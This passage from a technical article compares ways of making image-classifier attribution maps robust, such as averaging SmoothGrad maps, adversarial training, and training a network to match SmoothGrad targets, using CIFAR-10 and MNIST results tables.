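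The two methods can be combined by training a smoother network and then averaging its maps. *Certified ℓ₂ Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* tested this combination in 2024 with four ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. One network had ordinary training, and the other three had different forms of adversarial training: TRADES, which protects predictions; IG-NORM; and IGR, which resembles IG-NORM but penalises the angle between the old and new maps.

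The experiment averaged maps over 300 points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius 0.5 around the image, and the attacks aimed directly at the averaged map. These are the shares of top-ranked pixels that survived:

| Map | Ordinary | IG-NORM | TRADES | IGR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 0.34 | 0.66 | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| Averaged gradient map | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
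| Averaged Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.65 | 0.85 |

Averaging helped the ordinary network, but it slightly reduced robustness for IG-NORM and TRADES and made almost no difference for IGR. The paper also used Kendall's rank correlation, which is the share of pixel pairs in the same order in two maps minus the share in opposite orders. For Integrated Gradients on the ordinary network, averaging raised the correlation from 0.17 to 0.38. On the three robust networks, the correlation fell by 0.02 to 0.06.

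Averaging has less to correct in a robust network, and the noise was also weak. In 3,072 dimensions, noise drawn from a ball of radius 0.5 has a standard deviation of about 0.009 per pixel value. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, that is less than a tenth of the lowest noise level that Smilkov and colleagues recommended for SmoothGrad. Stronger noise might have improved stability more, but it might also have reduced faithfulness.

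Unlike Ajalloeian's, this experiment applied both kinds of smoothing to the same architecture and images. Changing the training raised the gradient map's overlap from 0.34 to as much as 0.84, while averaging raised it only to 0.39. Training clearly helped more at this noise level, although IGR trains the network specifically to resist attacks on maps.

Chen and colleagues also attacked SmoothGrad maps of their trained networks and reached conclusions similar to those for plain gradient maps. It therefore seems sensible to measure the plain map of a retrained network first, and to add averaging only if that improves the results. Averaging takes up to 50 passes, and the user loses one of the main advantages of retraining, an exact map of the deployed network.

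### Training a network to match SmoothGrad maps

SmoothGrad can also be part of the training process. Noack, Ahern and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study on the Relation between Network Interpretability and Adversarial Robustness*, asked whether training a network to have clear gradient maps would make its predictions harder to attack. They proceeded as follows:

1. Train a first network adversarially.
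2. Compute its SmoothGrad map for every training image, with σ = 0.15 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1 and N = 50.
3. Set every score within one standard deviation of the map's mean to zero, so that only the strongest positive and negative scores remain.
4. Train a second network on the unaltered images, using the finished maps as targets for its gradient maps.

If I(x) is the target map and h(x) the second network's gradient map for the correct class, the loss for each image is

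classification loss − λ₁ · cos(h(x), I(x)) + λ₂ · ‖h(x)‖

The cosine term rewards a gradient that points in the same direction as the target, and the last term keeps the gradient short. Because a shorter gradient can protect predictions by itself, Noack and colleagues needed controls to show that the content of the maps mattered. They trained other networks to match plain gradient maps, maps from an ordinary network, and SmoothGrad maps with randomly shuffled pixels. They also tested Jacobian regularisation, which shrinks the gradients of all the class scores without a target map.

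These are the results on CIFAR-10 when the first network had trained against changes of Euclidean length up to 80/255:

| Training | Ordinary accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack, length 80/255 (%) | Accuracy under attack, 8 levels per pixel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 95.0 | 11.8 | 0.0 |
| Jacobian regularisation | 85.4 | 59.0 | 2.5 |
| Shuffled SmoothGrad maps | 85.7 | 58.2 | 1.9 |
| SmoothGrad maps of an ordinary network | 84.4 | 53.8 | 1.8 |
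| Plain gradient maps of the robust network | 85.4 | 62.5 | 8.2 |
| SmoothGrad maps of the robust network | 85.7 | 63.7 | 14.3 |
| Adversarial training (the first network) | 90.3 | 75.1 | 25.4 |

Against the attack limited by Euclidean length, most of the protection came from shrinking the gradient, since shuffled maps worked nearly as well as intact ones. Against the attack limited per pixel, the content of the maps mattered much more. Accuracy was 14.3 per cent with SmoothGrad targets, 8.2 per cent with plain gradients and 1.9 per cent with shuffled maps. Noack and colleagues tuned λ₁ and λ₂ on the plain gradient maps and then reused those values, so SmoothGrad's advantage can't be due to better tuning.

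A further test on MNIST supports the same conclusion. The researchers shuffled between 10 and 100 per cent of the pixels in the target maps and trained a new set of networks at each level. More shuffling made the networks easier to attack, even though their gradients became shorter, so gradient length alone can't explain the protection.

SmoothGrad didn't always do better than plain gradients. When the first CIFAR-10 network had trained against changes four times as long, plain gradient targets did slightly better under both attacks limited by Euclidean length. The second network remained well behind the first on CIFAR-10. It overtook the first only on MNIST under strong per-pixel attacks. When these attacks could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the pixel range, the second network's accuracy was 41.2 per cent, compared with 32.1 per cent for the first.

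Noack and colleagues do not present this as a practical defence, because it requires an adversarially trained network first. Under the assumptions of the compute estimate, training that network with 7 attack steps would take 40 million passes. The SmoothGrad maps would add 2.5 million, and the second network another 15 million if matching the maps triples the passes needed to train it. The total is more than 11 times as many passes as ordinary training, and the second network usually resists attacks less well than the first.

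The experiment also measured only the robustness of the predictions, so it doesn't show whether the second network's maps were more stable. SmoothGrad targets change slowly between nearby images, which gives some reason to expect that they were. But the loss, like a curvature penalty, is applied only at the training images.

In 2026, Bhusal and colleagues measured the maps of networks that combined adversarial training with smoothing, but they used blurred feature maps instead of SmoothGrad targets. On CIFAR-10, the blur lowered accuracy under attack only slightly, from 54.3 to 53.9 per cent. Attacking the maps of a network trained on SmoothGrad targets, with shuffled targets as a control, would directly test the missing part of Noack and colleagues' idea.
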